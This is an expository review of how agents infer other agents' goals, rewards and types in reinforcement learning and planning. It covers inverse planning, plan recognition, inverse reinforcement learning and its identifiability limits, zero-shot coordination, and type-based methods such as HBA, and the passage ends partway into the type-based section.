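# Modelling and Inferring the Intent of Other Agents in Reinforcement Learning and Planning

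## The problem of acting with a partner whose intent is hidden

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting other decision-makers, human or artificial, from what they do. Programs need it wherever they act beside someone they do not control, such as at a poker table, in traffic or on a factory floor. In a task from *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014), a worker places screws at three positions on a workbench and a robot drills them. Some workers, labelled "efficient", want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place. Others, labelled "safe", want it to wait until all three are in. The robot cannot see which type a new worker is, but the right move after the first screw depends on her type.

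### Hidden intent as a hidden part of the state

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *state* describes the parts of the situation that affect what happens next, here which positions hold a screw and which screws already have their hole. An *action* is something the ego agent (the agent under design, here the robot) can do, such as drilling a given screw or waiting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a *reward* is a number that scores each action in each state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, usually with later ones scaled down by a discount factor.

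The worker acts too. She is the partner, a word that covers teammates, opponents and human users alike. If the robot knew her policy $\pi_p$, she would pose no special difficulty, because it could average over her possible actions $b$ and treat her as part of the machinery of the world:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_p(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

This leaves an ordinary MDP. Its optimal policy is the *best response* to her, the policy that yields the most reward with (or against) that particular partner.

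When the partner's intent is hidden, the robot faces a different MDP for each value of $\theta$, the hidden cause of her behaviour. Each MDP has its own best response, and the robot does not know which MDP it is in. The standard solution is to include $\theta$ in the state. The full state is then the pair $(s, \theta)$, but the robot sees only $s$. A decision problem with a partly hidden state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP policy maps the visible state and a *belief* to an action. The belief is a probability distribution over the values of $\theta$, which the robot updates as it observes her actions.

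The robot's best action depends on its belief about the worker. Suppose, for illustration, that drilling at once gives a reward of 1 with an efficient worker and −2 with a safe one, while waiting gives 0 with either. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to "efficient", the expected reward for drilling is $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$. It should drill when $p$ exceeds two thirds and otherwise wait.

Intent can enter such a model through the partner's actions or through the reward. If $\theta$ is the exit another driver is heading for, it affects how she drives, so her actions are evidence of it. In the drilling task, $\theta$ is the worker's preference about what the *robot* does, and it enters through the reward. If a worker who prefers safety and one who prefers efficiency place their screws in the same way, the robot can't tell them apart by watching them, so Nikolaidis and colleagues had each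 worker demonstrate the drilling beforehand.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, write the general problem in much the same form. Each episode draws the partner's traits $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$, and the ego agent maximises its return averaged over that distribution:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\, \pi_p(z)} \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t r_t \Big]$$

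Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The resulting policy is optimal for the assumed mix of partners, but it is not guaranteed to perform well with a partner that $p(z)$ leaves out.

### What there is to infer

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of interest. The choice of property determines what the ego agent can do with the prediction.

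The narrowest thing the ego agent can infer is its partner's next action. A planner can use this prediction directly. For example, Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures, can sample the partner's moves from the model. But a model that only records how often she took each action in each situation can't predict what she will do in a new one. Knowing her *goal*, the state she is trying to reach, lets the ego agent plan much further ahead, for instance by fetching a part before she needs it. Her *reward function* adds the trade-offs behind the goal, so the ego agent can predict what she would do in a new situation by working out which action would give her the most reward. This prediction assumes that she maximises reward, which people don't always do because they make mistakes.

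A *type* is one complete hypothesis, from a finite list, about how the partner behaves. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats each type as a black-box program that takes the history as input and outputs action probabilities, so a type can even describe a partner who learns. If the true type or a similar one is on the list, a few observations are often enough to find it. Reconstructing the partner's *whole policy* without a list is more general but much harder. A model that conditions on the partner's last $n$ observations, each with $m$ possible values, may need $m^n$ separate action distributions, which is 100,000 for five observations with ten possible values each. Learning the policy as a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) is NP-complete even approximately, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst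 case.

Finally, the partner has *beliefs* of her own, including beliefs about the ego agent. These matter when her action depends on what she expects the ego agent to do, as in a bluff. Modelling them leads to a regress of beliefs about beliefs, and the computation required grows quickly.

"Intent" can therefore mean a goal, a reward function, a type or a policy, and a paper's claim to infer it means little until one knows which. The richest target is not always the best, because a trait is worth inferring only to the extent that it would change what the ego agent does. Mon-Williams and colleagues found some evidence of this in networks that were not explicitly trained to model their partners. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve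 soup, and the ego agent could assign the partner to either job. They then fitted simple linear decoders to the network's memory to predict the partner's speeds. The decoders did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as play went on. They did best on networks trained with varied partners and the power to assign jobs, and clearly worse on networks trained without that power. Accuracy rose somewhat in every condition, however, so the effect is one of degree, and the paper's title rather overstates it.

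Albrecht and Stone sort the methods for making such inferences into seven families, and theirs remains the classical map.

| Method | What the model predicts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities, learned from observed actions | Can learn any behaviour that its structure can express | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities, from a list of known types | Fast adaptation if the true type or a similar one is on the list | Wrong predictions if it is not, and the belief gives no warning |
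| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Many learning algorithms to choose from | Hungry for data and hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The goal and, to some extent, later actions | Very useful for long-term planning | Someone has to write the library of plans; most methods assume an unaware partner |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating the partner's own reasoning | Takes in beliefs about beliefs | Expensive; assumes a rational partner |
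| Graphical models | Action probabilities, from a diagram of the partner's decision | Makes causal beliefs and preferences explicit | Scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
| Group modelling | Joint actions, goals or plans of a team | Captures choices that depend on each other | Very complex reasoning |

The survey's list of assumptions is as useful as its map of methods. The list covers whether the partner randomises, whether her behaviour can change, and whether the modeller knows which parts of the history she attends to. It also covers whether several partners choose independently, whether they share the ego agent's goals, and how much of the state and of their actions the ego agent can see. Only three of the 29 entries in the survey's table of policy-reconstruction work allow the partner's behaviour to change, compared with half of the 18 entries for type-based reasoning. The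 map is dated in one respect. Since the survey appeared in 2018, many methods have replaced the hand-made list of types with an embedding, a short vector of numbers that a neural network learns to summarise the partner's behaviour.

### Three settings and what each assumes about the partner

*Opponent modelling* is the oldest name, and many researchers use it for modelling any other agent. It comes from games such as chess, where programs traditionally planned against a worst-case opponent who never makes mistakes. Real players do make mistakes, and a program that models those mistakes can win by more than it would with cautious play. In this setting the ego agent cannot assume that its partner is friendly, and the model is useful only if it reveals habits that the ego agent can exploit.

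*Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with teammates the agent has never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises it by three assumptions. First, the agents had no chance to coordinate beforehand, whether by training together or by agreeing on roles. Second, the ego agent controls only itself, and can influence its teammates only through how their existing policies respond to its actions. Third, all the agents share a common objective, though a teammate may have further aims that don't conflict with it. For example, a striker paid per goal still wants the team to win. The teammates may be people or programs of any origin. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models that must work together in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

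In *zero-shot coordination*, the ego agent cannot adjust its policy once play begins. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine separate designers whose agents must work together on first meeting, such as carmakers whose vehicles share a road. The designers can agree on a learning algorithm, but not on the policies it produces or on names for the actions. This setting makes the strong assumption that someone built the partner for this very situation, using the same method.

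Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. A game from Hu and colleagues suggests that the two differ instead in where they assume the partner comes from. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play, against copies of itself, settles on one of the nine at random, so two agents from separate training runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an ad hoc teammate facing a population of such agents can do no better than pull one of the nine as well and earn the same 0.11. If both players instead reason that only the tenth lever stands out, they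 earn 0.9. The best lever therefore depends on the assumption about the partner, even though the game and the rewards are the same.

Zero-shot coordination is meant to let agents cooperate without relying on arbitrary conventions, but this has proved hard to formalise. Hu and colleagues proposed *other-play*, which trains a policy to do well with copies of itself whose actions and observations are randomly relabelled. In preliminary tests, their agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with human players of the card game Hanabi. But Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play can have several incompatible optimal solutions, so two designers may still end up with different ones. Adding an agreed tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal for the problem as they formalised it. However, that rule is itself the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was meant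 to avoid, and they conclude that the formal problem does not capture its intended purpose. *OvercookedV2* (2025) notes a more practical limit, which is that the designer must know beforehand which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and in Overcooked these differ between kitchens.

### Four guarantees

Theoretical results about partner models come in four kinds, and readers easily take one for another.

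*Correct prediction* means that the ego agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities of the partner's actions along the course that play takes. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule achieve correct prediction in infinitely repeated games if their beliefs satisfy absolute continuity. This condition requires a player to assign positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) notes that the result holds whatever strategy the player itself follows.

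*Identification* means that the belief settles on the true hypothesis. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this. For example, a robot that always waits for the third screw before drilling may predict every move its worker makes and never learn whether she would have objected to earlier drilling. If two hypotheses differ only in situations the ego agent never brings about, they will always fit the evidence equally well. To tell them apart, the agent has to bring about one of those situations, which may itself change how the partner behaves.

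*High return* means getting nearly as much reward as the best response to the true partner would. Perfect forecasts do not guarantee high return. For example, the waiting robot wastes time all day when it works with an efficient worker. A true model is also not strictly necessary, since Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy give conditions under which an ego agent completes its task optimally even when its hypothesised types are wrong.

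When two agents model each other, predicting well and playing well can conflict. Nachbar (1996) pointed out that a player who optimises against his own beliefs may choose a strategy that his opponent's beliefs had ruled out. Foster and Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games of incomplete information in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. These results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes compatible beliefs, but they show that this assumption is strong.

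*Bounded regret* compares the ego agent with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. With $u$ for the payoff, $a_t$ for the ego agent's action and $b_t$ for the partner's, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) \,\big]$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall approaches zero. Such a bound can hold against any partner, so it does not depend on a correct list of hypotheses about her. But regret is calculated with the partner's actions held fixed, even though she might have acted differently if the ego agent had. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Against a partner who copies the ego agent's last move, permanent defection has zero regret because defecting was the better reply to each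 of her moves. Yet it earns about 1 point a round, when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

### The order of work

Mirsky and colleagues divide the designer's job into representing what the ego agent knows, modelling its teammates, selecting actions and adapting to change. If we allow for the model being wrong, the steps are, in order, to choose the hypotheses, update the belief over them, plan, guard against the model's errors, and test.

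Early choices about how to represent a partner's intent constrain later steps. A planner that samples the partner's moves needs hypotheses it can run as programs, so a label like "defensive" is not enough. Beliefs over a fixed list of hypotheses always sum to one, so one hypothesis can look convincing even when all of them are false. The ego agent needs a separate check to detect this problem, known as misspecification. Testing requires held-out partners, which the designer has excluded from training. Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2022 that the field had no standard comparison between methods, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still lists gaps of this kind in existing benchmarks. It tries to fill them with a controlled set of teammates, some of them held out, and separate tests for unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar kitchens.

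## Inferring a goal or a reward from observed actions

The first of these steps, choosing the hypotheses, is easiest when the intent is a goal. A planning program can work out how a sensible partner would walk to each exit or build each tower, so nobody has to record people doing it. The ego agent can then compute how probable the observed actions would be under each goal, and shift its belief towards the goals that make them probable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, call this inverse planning and compare it to vision, which works back from an image to the scene that produced it.

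### Inverse planning

The method needs a rule that links goals to actions, and the usual choice is the *softmax* or *Boltzmann* model. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ to a partner with goal $g$, meaning the return she can expect if she takes $a$ now and acts well afterwards. She then picks $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

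The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she takes the best action. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost never errs. Under this model costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. Once the ego agent has seen the actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$, Bayes' rule gives its belief:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

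Suppose the partner can move right or up. Right is worth 1 more than up if she has goal 1, and 1 less if she has goal 2. Each move to the right multiplies the odds on goal 1 by $e^{\beta}$. If the two goals start out equally likely, the odds after two moves to the right are $e^{2\beta}$, so the probability of goal 1 is 0.88 if $\beta$ is 1 and over 0.99 if $\beta$ is 3. Since the observations are the same, the extra confidence comes entirely from assuming that she chooses more carefully.

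That assumption can mislead the ego agent. A partner with goal 1 whose true $\beta$ is 1 will open with two upward moves about 7% of the time. After seeing those moves, an ego agent that assumes $\beta = 3$ would be more than 99% sure of the wrong goal.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and rated what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four example paths and predicted which way the dot would go from a new start. The table gives the correlation between these judgements and the predictions of four models. Three use inverse planning with different assumptions about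 goals, and the fourth uses only the dot's latest move.

| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in retrospect | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the latest-move rule did almost as well as the best planning model because all four models made similar predictions on most trials. The difference was clearer when the wall had a gap. Suppose the dot goes round the wall even though the gap offered a shortcut to goal B. When its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The latest-move rule gave the two goals about equal probability. If the dot then turned sharply towards B, people changed their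 minds at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

These correlations measure agreement with human judgments, and the dot had no real goal against which to check those judgments. The experiments therefore support inverse planning as a description of how people infer each other's goals, but they do not test whether its inferences are accurate. The fitted values of $\beta$ also give designers a reason for caution, because a low $\beta$ often means that the list of goals is too limited to explain what the partner did, so the model treats the partner's detours as noise. On the same ratings from the first experiment, the best value was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the model with changing goals. In the third experiment, the subgoal model fitted best at 5.0.

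### Goal recognition by comparing plan costs

The softmax model needs the value of every action under every goal, which usually means solving a separate MDP per goal. This is infeasible in a problem with $10^{30}$ states. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) instead uses classical planners, which search for an efficient sequence of actions given a description of what each action requires and changes. Its first method keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

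In one example, the partner rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees her lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T. Only "tray" still has a 14-move plan that includes all three actions, so the observer infers that she is spelling "tray". This method works without observing every move and without a hand-written library of plans, but a single wasted step can rule out her true goal.

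To fix this, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with a probability. For each goal $G$ and observed sequence $O$, a planner finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the cheapest plan that contains the observations, and the cost $c(G,\bar O)$ of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood depends on the difference:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\beta\,[\,c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)\,]\big)}$$

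Two planner calls per goal give the likelihoods, which Bayes' rule then turns into a belief over goals. In the paper's example, an agent moves across a grid where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost $\sqrt2$. After six moves, the cheapest route to goal A that includes those moves costs 3.17 more than the cheapest one that doesn't. For goal C the difference is 0.83. If $\beta$ is 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so with equal priors C is about 7.5 times as probable as A.

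Comparing with plans that *avoid* the observations can distinguish between goals that a comparison with the optimal plan overall cannot. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes a first step up, and three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and one to each side. The step is on a shortest route to each goal. But every shortest route to the goal straight ahead starts with that step, while the other two goals also have shortest routes that start with a step sideways, so the step up is better evidence for the goal straight ahead.

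Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six families of problems. In the block-word family, with 20 possible words and half of the partner's actions visible, an optimal planner took about 24 minutes per problem. The true goal was always ranked top, but an average of 2.2 goals shared that rank. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the method took only 53 seconds but ranked the true goal top just 54% of the time. On network-intrusion problems, the same quick planner took about four seconds and did as well as the optimal one. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the planner's cost estimates. In four of the six families the partner followed an optimal plan, so the tests are rather weak evidence of how the method handles careless partners.

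The formula also uses only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that does not. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the observations, the method gives those observations a probability of one half instead of the correct one quarter. The method also assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that both the observer and the observed agent know the initial state.

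### Partners whose plans fail

People also fail to reach their goals, often because they did not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze containing locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed two other keys to get there, and so puts the gem out of reach. No successful plan for reaching the blue gem contains that move, so a method based on plan costs rules the gem out just when a human observer would become sure that the agent wants it.

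They solve this by modelling the partner as a planner with a limited search budget. She draws the budget at random, searches for a plan until it runs out, and then follows a partial plan towards the most promising state she has found. She plans again when she reaches the end of that partial plan or when something unexpected happens. This model puts the randomness mainly in how she plans, whereas the softmax model puts it in each separate action.

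The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It uses each guess to predict the next observation, then raises the weights of the guesses that gave good predictions. It extends a partial plan only when the partner has reached the end of it. This saves most of the computation, because the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, the algorithm can drop the weak ones and propose new goals or new plans from the point where the old ones went wrong.

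Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, implemented as the softmax method with exact Bayesian updating. In the key maze, their algorithm took 0.86 seconds per step on average, while this baseline took 154 seconds and still had not converged, so its answers were no better than chance. A second, "oracle" baseline received the partner's full path beforehand, which no real observer could have. Early in the key maze, the new algorithm ranked the true goal first more often than the oracle did (74% against 44%). Three quarters of the way through, the oracle was more accurate in all four test domains. The new algorithm is therefore faster and, in most domains, better at early guesses.

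In a pilot with eight people, the algorithm's goal inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle baseline. One reason for the gap is that the baseline's softmax noise model makes it fairly likely that a partner will undo her last few moves by chance. When she turned back for a forgotten key, the baseline therefore kept favouring the wrong gem.

The main accuracy tests favour the algorithm because their suboptimal paths came from the same planning model it assumes. The tests on real people are more convincing. On 30 paths from each of five people, the algorithm ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the key maze and 73% in a block-word task, again at the three-quarter mark. All of these tests used a short list of final goals and had no chance events.

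### From goals to rewards

A goal is a reward that the partner collects in one kind of place, so it can't express a trade-off such as her willingness to walk an extra four minutes to avoid traffic. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a whole reward function from behaviour, usually assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The features might be minutes spent and noise endured, and the weights $w$ are unknown. Designers usually fit the weights to one person, or to a cluster of similar users if each has given few demonstrations.

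The first procedure is *feature matching*. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. A policy with the same totals as the partner therefore earns the same return, whatever her weights are. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weight vector of bounded length under which the partner outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. Some mixture of the collected policies then nearly matches her feature totals. Of the four guarantees, this procedure provides the one on return, and it does not identify her weights.

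*Maximum entropy* is the second procedure and, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, it has mostly replaced the methods based on margins. Many distributions over trajectories have the right feature totals, and this procedure selects the most random of them. In a world without chance events, a trajectory $\tau$ with feature totals $f(\tau)$ then has probability

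$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\big(w \cdot f(\tau)\big)$$

This applies the same softmax model to whole trajectories. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the partner's feature totals with those the model predicts. If she meets less traffic than predicted, it lowers the weight on traffic. It repeats the comparison and adjustment until the totals agree.

Suppose a courier takes a quiet path on three trips out of four, although it takes 14 minutes and the busy road takes only 10. The model fits these trips if the quiet path's total reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than the road's. If each minute lowers her reward by 0.1, quietness must add 1.5, and if each minute lowers it by 0.5, quietness must add 3.1. Her trips fit both reward functions equally well. A second choice, between two equally quiet paths of 10 and 14 minutes, would distinguish them, because she would take the shorter path 60%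 of the time under the first and 88% under the second.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some ambiguities are harder to remove than the one in the courier example. If a partner always acts optimally, multiplying her reward by a positive number doesn't change her behaviour. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change it either, provided that she can't affect how long the task lasts. If she can, the constant can change what she does. For example, if each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, adding 1 per step removes any reason for her to hurry.

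Multiplying a softmax partner's reward by a constant $c$ changes her behaviour, unless $\beta$ is divided by $c$ as well. Action values scale with the reward, so a reward of $cR$ with rationality $\beta/c$ gives exactly the same probabilities as $R$ with $\beta$. An observer therefore can't tell from her actions whether she cares a great deal but chooses carelessly, or cares little and chooses carefully. This doesn't affect predictions of her actions, but it matters when a robot has to decide whether helping her justifies making someone else worse off. A designer can fix $\beta$ by convention, or include an outcome whose value is already known, such as a sum of money.

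*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, zero wherever the task can end, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel in sequence and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the partner's actions. The value of every action in state $s$ drops by the same $\Phi(s)$, so optimal behaviour and the softmax probabilities stay the same. For example, if the potential is 5 at a doorway and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the new reward is 5 higher for entering the doorway and 5 lower for leaving it. An observer could conclude that the partner likes being in the doorway, and none of her actions would contradict this.

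Watching her under another discount factor $\gamma'$ can help, because the cancellation works only for the $\gamma$ in the formula. At $\gamma'$ there is a remainder of $(\gamma - \gamma')\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$, which depends on where she goes. An experimenter can change the effective discount factor by announcing a chance that the task will end after each step. Changing the environment also helps if the reward may depend only on the state and action. The potential then enters the reward as an average over next states, which changes when the same action leads somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing *optimal* policies under all possible transition rules would leave only scale and constant undetermined, but their own result concerns partners who are not optimal.

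### Unusual wants or bad planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly and ask which pair produced it. Without assumptions about $p$, every reward function fits, since for any $R$ there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$. For any policy the ego agent then follows on her behalf, there is a reward function that fits the observations and under which the policy's regret (its shortfall from the best policy for that reward) is at least half the worst possible.

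One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, as it does with other problems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, and the argument is short. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so a description of any pair that fits is also, with a few extra symbols, a description of $\pi$. Now consider three absurd explanations:

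- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and she greedily maximises immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and she greedily *minimises* immediate reward.

A program can build each of these from $\pi$ with a few more symbols, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. We can also reverse the sign of the reward in a sensible pair $(p, R)$ and add a planner that reverses it back. The result fits equally well and is hardly any longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who seeks a thing competently from someone who hates it and always gets it by mistake.

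The claims about the absurd pairs and the reversed reward are proved, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, but the reversed reward is a serious problem even without the conjecture. They support the conjecture by pointing to how much detail human bias contains. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to contain such facts.

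The result is also harmless for some purposes. All the pairs that fit produce the same policy, so an ego agent that only needs to predict its partner in a familiar environment can use any of them, even an absurd one. The choice matters when the ego agent uses the reward to help her or to predict her in a new environment. In an assistance game, where the ego agent's own objective is the partner's hidden reward, inferring $R$ with the wrong sign would make the ego agent work against her.

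Observing the partner in more environments does not solve this problem, because a partner with a reversed reward and a reversed planner behaves like a sensible one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible thing to want, which observation alone can't supply. Every method above already makes some. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive, for instance, excludes a partner who prefers whatever is worst for her. The limited planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is a richer normative assumption that lets an observer treat a wasted key as a mistake rather than a lack of interest in the gem. Other researchers assume a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and infer its strength together with the reward. If they assume the wrong bias, though, the observer infers the wrong reward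 and mistakes the partner's repeated errors for something she wants.

The other obvious remedy is to ask her. Her answers can reveal comparisons that her behaviour never does. If we asked her to choose between a walk that ends in the doorway and one that ends in the corridor, her answer would show whether she values the doorway itself. But answering is also an action, and we can treat her answer as a report of her reward only if we assume that she understands the question and answers sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Direct questions still require an assumption, but they are worth asking because sincerity is a much weaker assumption than rationality in everything she does.

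### When a teammate's goals differ

Ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have aims of their own, but nearly all the work on it gives everyone the same reward. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop that assumption. What the ego agent needs from goal inference in their setting is fairly modest, namely whether the teammate's goals overlap with its own. Some goals need two agents and others need one. The goals worth pursuing are those that reward the ego agent and that it can either reach alone or share with a teammate:

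$$\mathcal{G}^* = \mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}} \cap \big(\mathcal{G}^{\text{teammates}} \cup \mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}\big)$$

In one of the two test games, a corner of a grid gives a reward of 1 to an agent that values it, but only if both agents go there, while an agent can get 0.2 at the centre on its own. Either choice is final. If the ego agent believes with probability $q$ that its teammate will come to the same corner, its expected reward there is $q$, so it should go there whenever $q$ exceeds 0.2. In the other game, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums, and some of the fruit takes two agents to pick.

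The GRILL method separates what to pursue from how to pursue it, because the best way to fetch an apple is the same for every agent. A network first learns the "how" by imitating recordings of simple scripted agents. Without information about the agents' real goals, it learns to assign each stretch of behaviour one of a small set of labels and to reproduce the actions that go with each label. Reinforcement learning then trains a second policy that only chooses the label.

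GRILL earned more reward than three baselines in the fruit game, whether the two agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. In that game, more than 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. It was still too cautious, passing up joint goals slightly more often than the baselines did. In the corner game, the methods performed almost equally when goals overlapped. When goals didn't overlap, every method, including GRILL, did considerably worse and too often went to a corner where no other agent would join it.

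Most of these results, however, involve little inference from behaviour. Each teammate displays a cue, which is a copy of its list of goals with random noise added. At the standard noise level (a variance of 0.05), rounding each entry of the cue to 0 or 1 would recover the correct value about 99% of the time. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore also tested a variant, GRILL-M, that learns to predict the teammate's actions and passes what it has learned to the policy that chooses goals. In the fruit game, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than plain GRILL at the standard noise level, 95% more at a variance of 1, and 143% more with no cue at all. This advantage may grow partly because plain GRILL earns less as the cue gets worse, but one would also expect it to grow if the teammate's actions supply the missing information. The experiments used one teammate at a time and let the ego agent see the whole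 grid.

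## Keeping a belief over a fixed list of partner types

Inverse planning assumes that the partner wants something and chooses her actions fairly sensibly. Many partners don't fit that description. A robot soccer player may follow hundreds of hand-written rules, and a person playing rock-paper-scissors may just repeat whatever won the last round. The *type-based method* doesn't need this assumption. The designer gives the ego agent a list of types, each of which is a whole behaviour, and the ego agent uses the partner's actions to judge which type she is likely to be.

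### Types as black boxes

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* introduced a formal model for this method, the *stochastic Bayesian game*, and an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The game has states, actions and transition probabilities, as an MDP does. But it has several players, and each has a private type that determines her payoffs and her strategy. Each step runs as follows:

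1. The game draws every player's type from a *type distribution* and shows each player only her own.
2. Each player chooses an action with the probabilities that her type prescribes for the history of play so far.
3. The players collect their payoffs and the game moves to a new state.

Usually the distribution puts all its probability on one type per player, so no player's type changes. The redrawing in step 1 matters only for partners who switch between behaviours.

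HBA controls one player. It is given the rules and its own payoffs, and it observes every state and action. The other players' types are unknown, so the designer supplies a list of guesses. Each type is a black box that turns the history into action probabilities, and it may contain a lookup table, a planner or a learning algorithm. Since a type gives probabilities for every possible history, HBA can predict what a player of that type would do in situations that have never come up.

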